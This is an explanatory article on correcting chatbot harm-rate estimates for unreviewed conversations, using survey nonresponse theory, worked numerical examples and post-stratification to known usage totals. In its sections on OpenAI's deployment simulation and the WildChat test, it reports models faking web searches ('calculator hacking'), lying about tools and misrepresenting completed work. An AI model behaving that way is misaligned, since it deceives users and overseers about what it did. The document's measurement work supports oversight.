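# Correcting estimates of AI harm rates for unreviewed and unreported conversations with known usage totals

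## What a harm rate measures and how conversations go missing

The harm rate of an AI model is the share of its conversations with users in which it produces a harmful output. Companies that run chatbots estimate it to see whether a new model behaves better than the last one and how many people a given problem affects. A large chatbot handles far more conversations than anyone could read, so the developer has reviewers, who may be people or other AI models, judge a random sample against a written definition of harm. Some conversations in the sample are never judged. A reviewer may run out of time, be unable to read the language, or close a distressing conversation halfway through. User complaints do not make up for the missing judgments, since most people who receive a harmful output do not report it.

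Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, which they call nonresponse. Some people picked for a survey never answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. One remedy is to adjust the answers using known totals, such as the number of men and women in the country. A developer has similar totals in its logs, such as the share of all conversations on each topic. How much these totals can correct a harm rate depends on what the rate counts and why the judgments are missing.

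To pin the rate down, a developer has to fix a period, a product and a harm definition. Within that period and product,

harm rate = conversations with at least one output that breaks the definition ÷ all conversations.

The tool used to apply a definition of harm matters as much as the definition's wording. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly, and ran two toxicity detectors over them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' replies. Detoxify, which could be run only on the languages it supports, flagged 1.6%.

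### Turns, conversations and users

Yan and colleagues also counted the conversations that contained at least one flagged reply, and by that measure both rates nearly doubled. The increase is larger when the unit changes from messages to users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per message and per weekly user for three kinds of distress. These rates measure signs of distress in users' conversations, not harmful outputs, but the choice of unit affects them in the same way.

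| What the rate counts | Per reply or message | Per conversation | Per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, OpenAI moderation tool (Yan and colleagues) | 3.2% | 5.8% | – |
| Toxic replies, Detoxify (Yan and colleagues) | 1.6% | 3.0% | – |
| Signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.01% | – | 0.07% |
| Signs of suicidal intent (OpenAI) | 0.05% | – | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot (OpenAI) | 0.03% | – | 0.15% |

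The user figure in the suicide row covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If both figures used the same definition, the gap would probably be wider than threefold.

A short formula links the units:

conversation rate = turn rate × (turns per conversation) ÷ (harmful turns per harmful conversation).

ShareChat conversations average 4.62 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. If each flagged reply were in a different conversation, about 15% of conversations would contain one. The actual figure is 5.8%, so a flagged conversation contains about two and a half flagged replies on average. The same reasoning applies to messages and users. Gizmodo converted OpenAI's percentages into counts: 0.07% of users is about 560,000 people a week, and 0.01% of the roughly 18 billion weekly messages is 1.8 million.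 That is about 3 flagged messages per flagged user, while the average user sends about 22 messages in total. Dividing 22 by 3 gives the sevenfold gap in the table.

Two published rates can therefore look comparable when they are not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's rates per 100,000 turns in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample user turns uniformly and grade only the reply that follows, so a forty-turn conversation gets forty times the weight of a one-turn conversation. Their rate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 35.2 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count whole conversations. They found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations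 with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The Claude figure is about twice the OpenAI one if the difference in units is ignored, but if conversations averaged five turns and each affected conversation held a single bad reply, the OpenAI rate would be 0.18% of conversations, higher than the Claude rate.

Converting user percentages into numbers of conversations after the fact requires assumptions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) scales OpenAI's weekly user percentages up to monthly numbers of conversations. It notes that one user may have several matching conversations and that a conversation running past the end of a week may be counted more than once. The paper also distinguishes the harm rate from total harm. In one of its cases, harm per exposure fell by almost half while exposure roughly tripled, so total harm rose.

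All of these counts miss some harm. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, and a person who acts on bad advice and later regrets it may never return to the chat to say so. They therefore call their figures for harm that had actually occurred a likely lower bound. Anthropic adds in its own account of the study that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. A rate per user could catch some of these cases, but it would require linking each person's conversations.

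### Where a conversation drops out

Suppose a user asks about a quarrel with a partner and the model answers harmfully. That conversation can go missing at several points before it is counted in a published harm rate.

The developer may exclude a conversation from the data. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but left out Temporary Chats, employees' traffic, the enterprise product, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their pipeline could not process, and conversations from users who do not allow their data to be used for model improvement. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained. Sharma and colleagues used a small screening model to remove purely technical conversations and those in which the user showed malicious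 intent. It also removed a little over 10% of the conversations they were looking for.

Retention limits and consent rules also exclude conversations. Anthropic keeps Claude conversations only for a limited time, so to measure a trend over a year, it had to use conversations that users had rated. It warns that people who give feedback may not be typical. When Anthropic checked an analysis of conversation types against human raters, the raters saw only conversations whose users had opted in, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Anthropic set all of these rules, some for good privacy reasons, and knows what they are, but it doesn't know the harm rate among the conversations they exclude.

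A conversation that stays in the data may still be left out of the sample. This is also the developer's choice, and it doesn't bias the estimate, because the developer knows every conversation's chance of selection and can correct for unequal chances. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples widely seen and risky-looking posts more heavily, then weights each sampled post to correct for this.

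A reviewer may skip a conversation that has been sampled. This loss is not part of the sampling design, and its probabilities are unknown. AI reviewers also skip conversations, and how those skips are counted can greatly change a result. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) asked several models to warn when an AI agent was about to break a rule. One of them, Fable 5.1, refused 649 of 4,200 requests. Its warnings were correct 25% of the time when refusals were counted as warnings and 76% of the time when they were excluded.

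The user could still report the conversation to the developer. But user reports also miss some conversations because, as Dobi and colleagues point out, people tend not to report content they went looking for.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot handles one million conversations in a week. The developer samples 10,000 of them at random. Reviewers skip 4,000 and label the other 6,000, judging 33 of those harmful. The raw harm rate is 33 ÷ 6,000 = 0.55%, which would mean 5,500 harmful conversations in the week. The log records a topic for every conversation, including the skipped ones.

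| Topic | Sampled | Labelled | Skipped | Share skipped | Harmful among labelled | Labelled harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 3 | 0.1% |
| General | 4,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 44% | 10 | 0.4% |
| Personal | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 67% | 20 | 4.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 33 | 0.55% |

Reviewers skip conversations most often in the topics where harm is most common. Personal conversations make up 15% of the sample but only 8% of the labels. The spread in harm rates between topics is plausible. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development, the largest topic. Disempowerment potential is their term for the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions.

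### Why the judgment is missing

Statisticians distinguish unit nonresponse, where a person does not take part in a survey, from item nonresponse, where the person takes part but leaves a question blank. A skipped conversation mostly resembles item nonresponse, because the developer still has its topic, language and length and lacks only the harm judgment. The closest equivalent to unit nonresponse is a sampled conversation that the user deletes before anyone can read it or record its features. The distinction matters because the corrections rely on recorded features, which such a conversation lacks.

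According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), the US Office of Management and Budget requires an analysis of nonresponse bias when a government survey's expected response rate is below 80%, or when fewer than 70% of respondents answer a given question. The 60% labelled in the example would be below both thresholds.

The share of missing labels matters less than the reason for them. The usual classification of reasons goes back to work the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. Akande, Madson and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Auxiliary Information on Marginal Distributions in Nonignorable Models*, write its categories as special cases of one model. Carried over to reviewers, with topic as the only recorded feature, it reads

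Pr(skipped) = h(a + b × topic + c × harmful),

where h is a function that turns any number into a probability, and "harmful" is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one.

- **Missing completely at random** (b = 0 and c = 0). The review tool crashes and loses 4,000 conversations regardless of content. The labelled ones are then simply a smaller random sample, and the raw rate has no systematic error.
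- **Missing at random** (b is not 0, c = 0). Personal conversations are long, and reviewers with a daily quota pass over many of them after a glance at the topic and the length. Among personal conversations, they skip harmful and harmless ones equally often. The raw rate is wrong, because it contains too few personal conversations, but the labelled personal conversations still represent the skipped ones.
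- **Missing not at random** (c is not 0). A reviewer opens a personal conversation, finds detailed encouragement of self-harm, and closes it without a judgment. Harmful conversations now go missing more often than harmless ones on the same topic, and the labelled ones no longer represent the rest.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, since it allows reviewers to skip some topics far more often than others. Whether it applies also depends on what the log contains. Suppose reviewers skip conversations in languages they read poorly, and the model does more harm in those languages. The missing judgments are missing at random if the log records each conversation's language, and missing not at random if it doesn't.

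The National Research Council gives a survey example of each of these last two situations. In a US survey of adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting the answers by sex corrected for this. Surveys of volunteering include too many volunteers because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. Standard adjustments cannot remove this excess because the pattern holds even within demographic groups. Reviewers who avoid harmful conversations would cause the opposite error, leaving too few harmful conversations in the reviewed sample.

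The data in the example can rule out only one of the three mechanisms. Reviewers skip 25% of technical conversations and 67% of personal ones, so the judgments are not missing completely at random. To choose between the other two mechanisms, the developer would have to know how often reviewers skip harmful conversations, but it has no judgments for the conversations they skipped. Akande and colleagues make the same point about their model, in which the data alone cannot determine c.

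Comparing respondents with nonrespondents on variables known for both can show that b is not zero, but it has no bearing on c. Official guidance can sound more hopeful. When item nonresponse is high, a standard of the US National Center for Education Statistics calls for an analysis to determine whether the data are missing at random, and suggests making this comparison.

A known total sometimes helps show which data are missing. Akande and colleagues imagine a random sample from a population known to be half men. Some people leave the question about their sex blank, and 70% of those who answer are women, so men must have left it blank more often. The developer has no such total for harm, because that is the number it is trying to find. It does have usage margins, which are the known distributions of logged features, such as topic, over all one million conversations.

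### How wrong the labelled-only rate is

Let m be the share of sampled conversations that reviewers skip, L the harm rate among the labelled ones and S the harm rate among the skipped ones. The harm rate H of the whole sample is the average of L and S, each weighted by its share:

H = (1 − m) × L + m × S.

Subtract this from L, and the error of the labelled-only rate is

L − H = m × (L − S).

When a harm rate is estimated only from labelled conversations, its error equals the share of conversations skipped times the difference between the harm rates in labelled and skipped conversations. Bose, a statistician at the National Center for Education Statistics, gives the same formula for surveys, averaged over repeated samples.

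In the example, m is 0.4 and L is 0.55%. Suppose that 62 of the 4,000 skipped conversations were harmful, so that S is 1.55%. The error is then 0.4 × (0.55 − 1.55) = −0.4 percentage points. A direct count gives the same error. There were 33 + 62 = 95 harmful conversations out of 10,000, a rate of 0.95%, so the raw rate of 0.55% misses more than two fifths of them. If only 22 of the skipped conversations had been harmful, S would equal L and the error would be zero, even with 4,000 conversations skipped.

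S is usually unknown, but sometimes a person labels the skipped cases by hand. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four models harmful requests in English and Somali and had a Claude model judge the 800 responses. The judge declined to label 34 of them, so Dahir labelled those. The models had complied with the harmful request in 48 of the 766 responses the judge labelled (6.3%) and in 3 of the 34 it declined (8.8%). Because the judge skipped 4.25% of the responses, leaving them out would have lowered the compliance rate by about 0.1 points, from 6.4% to 6.3%. Three cases are too few to conclude that the judge avoided the worst responses. But all three were in Somali, as were 22 of the 34 the judge declined, so leaving them out would have changed the Somali rate more.

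Because the error is a product, a high skipped share does not by itself mean a large error. The National Research Council cites a 2008 review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also describes two Pew surveys, one with a 25% response rate and a slower, more thorough one with 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons. The Belgian health interview survey, however, had a response rate of 61.4%, close to the 60% in the example, and its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% lower than the census figure. If the census is right and nonresponse explains the whole gap, the formula implies that nonrespondents were in poor health about 1.6 times as often as respondents. That difference is fairly modest, and reviewers who put aside disturbing conversations could easily create a bigger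 one between skipped and reviewed conversations.

The formula does not include sample size, although a larger sample does reduce the random error that comes from drawing some conversations and not others. With 6,000 labels and 33 harmful conversations, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.36% to 0.74%. With ten times as many conversations sampled and the same skipping, it narrows to between 0.49% and 0.61%. If the true rate is 0.95%, neither interval contains it, and the narrower one gives a false impression of precision. The typical total error, which combines the random error with the 0.4 percentage points from skipping, falls only from 0.41 to 0.40 points for ten times the reviewing work. Even if the developer sent all one million conversations to review, the raw figure would still be 0.4 points too low as long as reviewers skipped the same kinds of conversations at the same rates.

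## Choosing usage margins and checking which traffic they cover

A usage margin, unlike a larger sample, can reduce the error that skipping causes. Suppose the logs in the example show that all one million conversations divide as the sample did, into 40% technical, 45% general and 15% personal. Weighting each topic's labelled harm rate by the topic's share of all conversations raises the estimate from 0.55% to 0.82%. The true rate is 0.95%, so this removes about two thirds of the error. Another margin might have removed none of it, and a badly matched one can push the estimate past the true rate.

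### What developers log and what they publish

For every conversation, a developer knows the user's plan, the product surface (the chat app, a coding tool or the API), the date, the number of turns, and whether the model called a tool such as web search. Software has to infer other features from the text. A language detector identifies the language, a classifier assigns a topic, and a safety filter flags conversations that look risky. The flag is an attractive margin because it is the feature most closely related to harm, but the developer can use it only if the same version of the filter has run on all the traffic, not just on the sampled conversations.

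Outsiders depend on the usage data companies publish, which mostly covers topics. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use. Anyone may download and reuse the figures if they credit Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*. The October release also divides work use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).

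*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main topic shares from that release, and *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) gives the share of requests made for work. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) gives the share of requests that seek information. OpenAI's earlier release, *From asking to doing* (2026), gives the share for making, analysing or finding images and other media.

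The newest figures for Claude come from Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026). It sorts conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, by their main output and reports the API separately. The last figure for coding is older and comes from The Decoder.

| What the share counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages asking for practical advice | 28.1% | September 2026 | Rijo |
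| ChatGPT messages about writing | 21.4% | September 2026 | Rijo |
| ChatGPT messages seeking information | about 20% | September 2026 | Southern |
| ChatGPT messages asking for coding help | 4.6% | September 2026 | Rijo |
| ChatGPT messages sent for work | 32.2% | September 2026 | Rijo |
| ChatGPT messages about images and other media | 7.8% | April–June 2026 | OpenAI |
| Claude conversations that mainly produce an explanation | 17% | Spring 2026 | Anthropic |
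| Claude conversations that mainly produce a document or report | 15% | Spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations for personal use, weekdays | about 35% | Spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations for personal use, weekends | just under 50% | Spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations about coding | 35% | February 2026 | The Decoder |

Coding makes up 35% of one company's traffic and under 5% of the other's. Some of that gap may exist because one company counts conversations and the other counts messages, and because they define categories differently. Even so, an outsider can't use ChatGPT's topic shares to weight a sample of Claude conversations.

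Outside researchers also need conversations to apply the margins to. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that researchers can study public chat datasets however they like, but that these datasets lean towards casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage, ran the data collection and gave them aggregate results.

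### The same population and period

A margin has to describe the same conversations the harm rate covers. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) shows how weighting to the wrong population can change results. Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Weighting their answers to the age and education of AI users moved the results by 0.6 percentage points on average. Weighting to the general adult population instead moved them by a further 3.6 points. ChatGPT's share as people's main assistant fell from 58% to 52%, and Gemini's rose from 25% to 31%.

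The general population is older and less educated than the population of AI users, so the weights counted a few respondents many times. This also reduced precision, so the 1,999 answers carried about as much information as 620 equally weighted ones. Matching the totals does not prevent this mistake, since weights can match the wrong totals as closely as the right ones.

A developer makes the same mistake if it weights a sample from its chat app to match topic shares across all its products, including its API and coding tools. Conversations on the same topic can be quite different from one product to another. In Anthropic's data, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article runs to 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, contains a single human prompt. The longer conversations give the model far more chances to produce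 something harmful.

The usage margin also has to cover the same period as the reviewed conversations. At weekends, Claude users move from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. If reviewers see only conversations from Monday to Friday, weighting them to a weekly margin uses weekday requests for emotional support to represent weekend ones, whose harm rate may differ. Some changes in usage are much more abrupt. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, the share of tax questions was eight times its daily average in May.

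*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) shows how much the reference date can matter, even for populations that change slowly. It compares a fixed dataset of a million fictional Korean personas with official population statistics by sex, age and province. The largest possible gap in any subgroup's share ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 percentage points, depending on which of 19 months served as the reference. Even on a single reference date, the gap ranged from 0.56 to 1.42 points, depending on whether the official count included foreign residents and Koreans living abroad.

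The Korean population changed by 1.6 points on this measure in fifteen months. Writing alone fell by about 13 points as a share of ChatGPT's messages in a little over two years. Last year's topic shares are therefore a much worse guide to current traffic than a slightly outdated census is to a population.

### The same definition in the sample and the total

Most published ChatGPT usage shares are based on messages, whereas the harm rate here is based on conversations. Suppose that personal conversations in the example average nine messages and all others average four. Personal conversations then make up 15% of conversations but 28% of messages. If the developer uses the message shares as its margin, the estimate is about 1.3%, compared with a true rate of 0.95%. This error is nearly as large as that of the raw figure, which was 0.4 points too low.

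Language figures can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI assigns each user to the language they use in the largest number of messages, then reports shares of users. A person who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Somali counts only as an English user. A margin built this way undercounts conversations in users' second languages, which reviewers are especially likely to skip if few reviewers read those languages.

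Definitions can also change between releases. Southern notes that the rise in information-seeking on ChatGPT looks smaller in the October release than in earlier data. Anthropic introduced a new classifier for its June report. Analysts should record the version as well as the month, so that they don't mistake a change in the labels for a change in users' behaviour.

### What topic classifiers do to the margin

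Nobody at OpenAI read the messages behind its usage shares. Classifiers assigned the labels to de-identified text, according to OpenAI. Such classifiers make mistakes, and the resulting share of a topic is

measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate,

where the hit rate is the proportion of conversations on the topic that the classifier recognises, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of other conversations that it wrongly assigns to the topic.

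If the earlier example has only two groups, personal and other, and the classifier labels every topic correctly, weighting gives an estimate of 0.80%, slightly less than with three groups. If the classifier instead labels 80% of personal conversations correctly and wrongly labels 5% of the others as personal, the measured personal share is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 16.25%. This is close to the true 15% because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel.

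What follows depends on who assigns topics in the sample. If reviewers do it by hand and do it correctly, the only error is in the margin. The estimate is then off by

(measured share − true share) × (harm rate in the topic − harm rate elsewhere),

which comes to 0.0125 × 3.8 points, or about 0.05 points. A false alarm rate of 10% would raise the measured share to 20.5% and the estimate to 1.01%, so a few more false alarms matter a good deal when the topic is small and risky.

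If the same classifier assigns topics in both the sample and the total, the definitions match and this error disappears. A less visible one takes its place, even if the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with harm or with skipping:

| Topic according to the classifier | Sampled | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Labelled harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1,625 | 675 | about 17 | 2.5% |
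| Other | 8,375 | 5,325 | about 16 | 0.3% |

Weighting these two groups to their measured shares raises the estimate by 0.11 points to 0.66%, compared with a rise of 0.25 points when the topics were correct. The correction is smaller because each group now mixes personal conversations with others. Of the 1,625 conversations in the "personal" group, 425 are about something else, and reviewers labelled those almost twice as often as the truly personal ones. The labelled part of the group therefore still contains too few personal conversations, and weighting the group as a whole cannot change that.

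Using the same classifier on both sides is still safer, because here it never pushes the estimate past the correctly weighted one. But a developer should have people check some of the classified conversations, especially in the topics with the most harm. The developer can then use the classifier's hit rate and false alarm rate to solve the first formula for the true share and see how much of the correction is lost to classification errors.

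### A link to both labelling and harm

Weighting to a margin changes the raw harm rate by a sum over its groups:

change = Σ (share of all conversations − share of labelled conversations) × labelled harm rate.

The terms for the three topics in the example are (40% − 50%) × 0.1% for technical, (45% − 41.7%) × 0.4% for general and (15% − 8.3%) × 4.0% for personal. They add up to 0.27 percentage points, nearly all from personal conversations.

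The sum is zero in two cases. If reviewers label every group equally often, each difference in brackets is zero. If every group has the same labelled harm rate, the differences cancel because both sets of shares add up to 100%. A margin therefore corrects bias only if its groups differ both in how often reviewers skip conversations and in their labelled harm rates.

Suppose half of 10,000 sampled conversations come from the phone app and half from the browser, and the review tool displays phone conversations badly. Reviewers label 4,500 of the browser conversations but only 1,500 of the phone conversations, and the harm rate among the labelled ones is 0.55% on both. Weighting by platform therefore leaves the estimate at 0.55%, with any bias it already had, even though reviewers skipped 70% of phone conversations.

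Weighting also increases the effect of chance on the estimate, because each phone conversation now counts three times as much as a browser conversation. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it falls from 6,000 to 4,500, as if the developer had reviewed a quarter fewer conversations, and the 95% interval widens from about ±0.19 to ±0.22 points.

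Song and Hong cite a simulation study of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. The reduction depended on how well these traits explained the answers. Pollsters weight by these traits partly because official totals exist for them, and a developer may be tempted to weight by plan or device for the same reason.

A margin that is correlated with harm but not with skipping doesn't make the estimate worse and can make it slightly more precise. The gain is tiny when harms are rare. In the example, harm rates range from 0.1% to 4.0% across topics, but topic accounts for only about 2% of the variation in whether a conversation is harmful.

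The developer can easily check whether a feature is linked to skipping, because it knows the features of skipped conversations. Checking the link to harm is harder because it relies on labelled conversations, and only 33 of those are harmful. With 20 harmful conversations out of 500, the harm rate for the personal topic could be between about 2% and 6%. If the same 33 cases were split over thirty topics, most of the rates would be guesswork. A few broad groups with clearly different harm rates are usually more useful than many narrow ones.

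### Uses with no labelled conversations

A weight is a group's share of all conversations divided by its share of labelled ones. If no one has labelled any conversation in the group, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Song and Hong could weight all 204 combinations of sex, age group and province because they had a million records, with at least 246 in each combination. A developer with 6,000 labelled conversations across ten topics, twenty languages and four products has 800 combinations, which average seven or eight labels each, but many will have none.

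The problem goes deeper than division by zero. Suppose that 5% of the traffic in the example comes from a coding agent whose sessions the review tool cannot open, and that the other 95% has a harm rate of 0.82%. The overall rate is then

0.95 × 0.82% + 0.05 × (harm rate of the agent).

The labels provide no information about the last term. The overall rate would be 0.78% if the agent never does harm and 5.78% if it always does. The developer can merge the agent's sessions with a group it has labelled, but this assumes that both have the same harm rate. Merging them with technical conversations gives 0.78%, while merging them with personal ones gives 0.98%. Both calculations run without errors, and the labelled conversations provide no evidence for choosing between them.

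Raking, which adjusts weights to one margin after another, can hide the gap. It needs only the total for each topic and the total for each product, so it may give a result even when a combination of topic and product has no labels. A developer should therefore count the labels in each important combination before weighting.

A group with very few labels is almost as bad. Ten labelled conversations with no harm are still compatible with a harm rate of up to 26%. By the same arithmetic, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a rare harm only if the true rate is at least about 0.003%.

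### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Such corrections are hard to test because the true harm rate is rarely known. OpenAI's work on forecasting misbehaviour does have a known answer to test against, and it separates errors caused by the mix of conversations from errors with other causes.

Williams and colleagues took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader model checked these replies for up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast for the new model. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real replies, and the team compared the results with the forecast. The study used roughly 1.3 million conversations, with about 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models.

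The study excluded some traffic, including Temporary Chats and conversations with attachments, so those groups have no sampled cases. They may differ from the rest. Zou found that people with more sensitive tasks use more privacy tools, a category that includes temporary chats. Excluding attachments removes many requests to analyse an image. These requests are part of a category that has grown since OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026 and that exceeds a tenth of messages in Brazil and Colombia, by OpenAI's count. The forecasts and the outcomes both come from the filtered traffic, so their agreement doesn't show whether the forecasts are accurate for the excluded traffic.

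Within that traffic, the forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically have been forecast as 15 or about 7. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for test sets made of prompts that earlier models had handled badly.

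For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than the much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption gave the better forecast in 9 of 20 categories. The simulation did better mainly where rates really changed, giving the better forecast in 8 of those 11 categories.

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model faked web searches. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of only about three.

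Williams and colleagues could trace where such errors came from, because after the release they had real conversations with GPT-5.4 as well. They made two comparisons:

- **The simulated environment.** They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations and compared the result with what it had actually done. The conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulation, for example from tools that behave differently.
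- **The mix of conversations.** They had GPT-5.4 reply in the same simulated environment to conversations with the older GPT-5.2 and to its own. Only the conversations differ.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects its simulation ran the model through different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

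Reweighting could not have corrected the 21-fold error. If harm rates within each group stay the same, reweighting cannot change the overall rate by more than the largest factor by which any group's share changes. Writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT's messages, which could lower the overall rate by a factor of 1.6 at most, even if every bad reply came up in writing tasks. A change in usage could explain a 21-fold error only if some kind of conversation had become at least 21 times as common between two successive models.

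The 2.5-fold error is the part that usage margins might reduce, though probably not eliminate. Conversations with GPT-5.2 contain its own earlier replies, and a newer model may respond differently to those than to its own, which adjusting topic shares can't correct. The team also found that rates typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. The team concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have produced better forecasts, which is consistent with the same-period rule.

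### The WildChat test

WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, gives outsiders a substitute for OpenAI's private conversations, which they cannot rerun. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took a random sample of 100,000 of these chats, had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

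There was good reason to expect failure. The conversations were two to three years old, about two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Heavy users are also overrepresented compared with a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out.

Still, the predictions were off by a factor of only about three on average, across 19 categories whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude. Individual predictions were much less reliable, and covering 95% of them requires a margin of error of about elevenfold in either direction. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a particular harm has doubled.

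The results were worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic use, in which the model works through a task with tools. These include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and calculator hacking. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that they report across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. The 37-fold figure probably comes from a different way of averaging, in which a few extreme misses dominate. WildChat did, however, reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate.

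Several of the problems with WildChat would respond differently to weighting:

| Source of error | Example | Could usage margins fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of topics has changed | Writing has lost over a third of its share on ChatGPT since 2024 | Yes, for topics that the old data contain |
| Some users are overrepresented | Heavy users dominate WildChat | Partly, given totals for user activity and a way to link each user's chats |
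| Conversations within a topic have changed | People ask a 2026 model for more than they asked GPT-3.5 | No |
| A use is missing | Long sessions with many tools | No |
| The simulation differs from the product | Calculator hacking in the GPT-5.4 forecast | No |
| The grader sees less | Without the model's reasoning, the average misalignment error grew from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold | No |

The row on overrepresented users is hard to act on because WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address and a location. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later, larger version of WildChat, treats its user-level results with caution for that reason. It also found large bursts of near-identical automated prompts, such as translation jobs, and dropped all data from September 2024 on. Weighting by topic would not have revealed these bursts, because a scripted translation job has the same topic as a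 person's request for a translation.

Neither OpenAI study weighted WildChat to match current usage shares, and published attempts to do so are hard to find. For three recent models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations, so weighting could reduce WildChat's error to roughly 1.75-fold at best. It would help little in the agentic categories, because WildChat has hardly any long tool-using sessions to weight up.

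An outsider could sort the WildChat conversations into the topics used in the Signals data and weight them to match the Signals topic shares. The target population would be slightly wrong, because Signals covers messages to all models on individual plans, while the real rates in both studies come only from OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI could avoid that mismatch because it has the topic shares for the traffic it graded. It could weight the 100,000 WildChat conversations to those shares and check whether the predictions move closer to the rates it has already measured.

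## Weighting labelled conversations to the known totals

The most direct way to use a known total is post-stratification, in which the labelled conversations in each group stand in for the skipped ones in that group. In the running example, the developer multiplies each topic's known share by its labelled harm rate:

0.40 × 0.1% + 0.45 × 0.4% + 0.15 × 4.0% = 0.82%.

The raw rate of 0.55% gave an estimate of 5,500 harmful conversations for the week, and the corrected estimate is 8,200. Weighting each labelled conversation by the number of sampled conversations it represents gives the same result.

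| Topic | Labelled | Known total per 10,000 | Weight | Harmful among labelled | Harmful after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1.33 | 3 | 4 |
| General | 2,500 | 4,500 | 1.80 | 10 | 18 |
| Personal | 500 | 1,500 | 3.00 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 6,000 | 10,000 | – | 33 | 82 |

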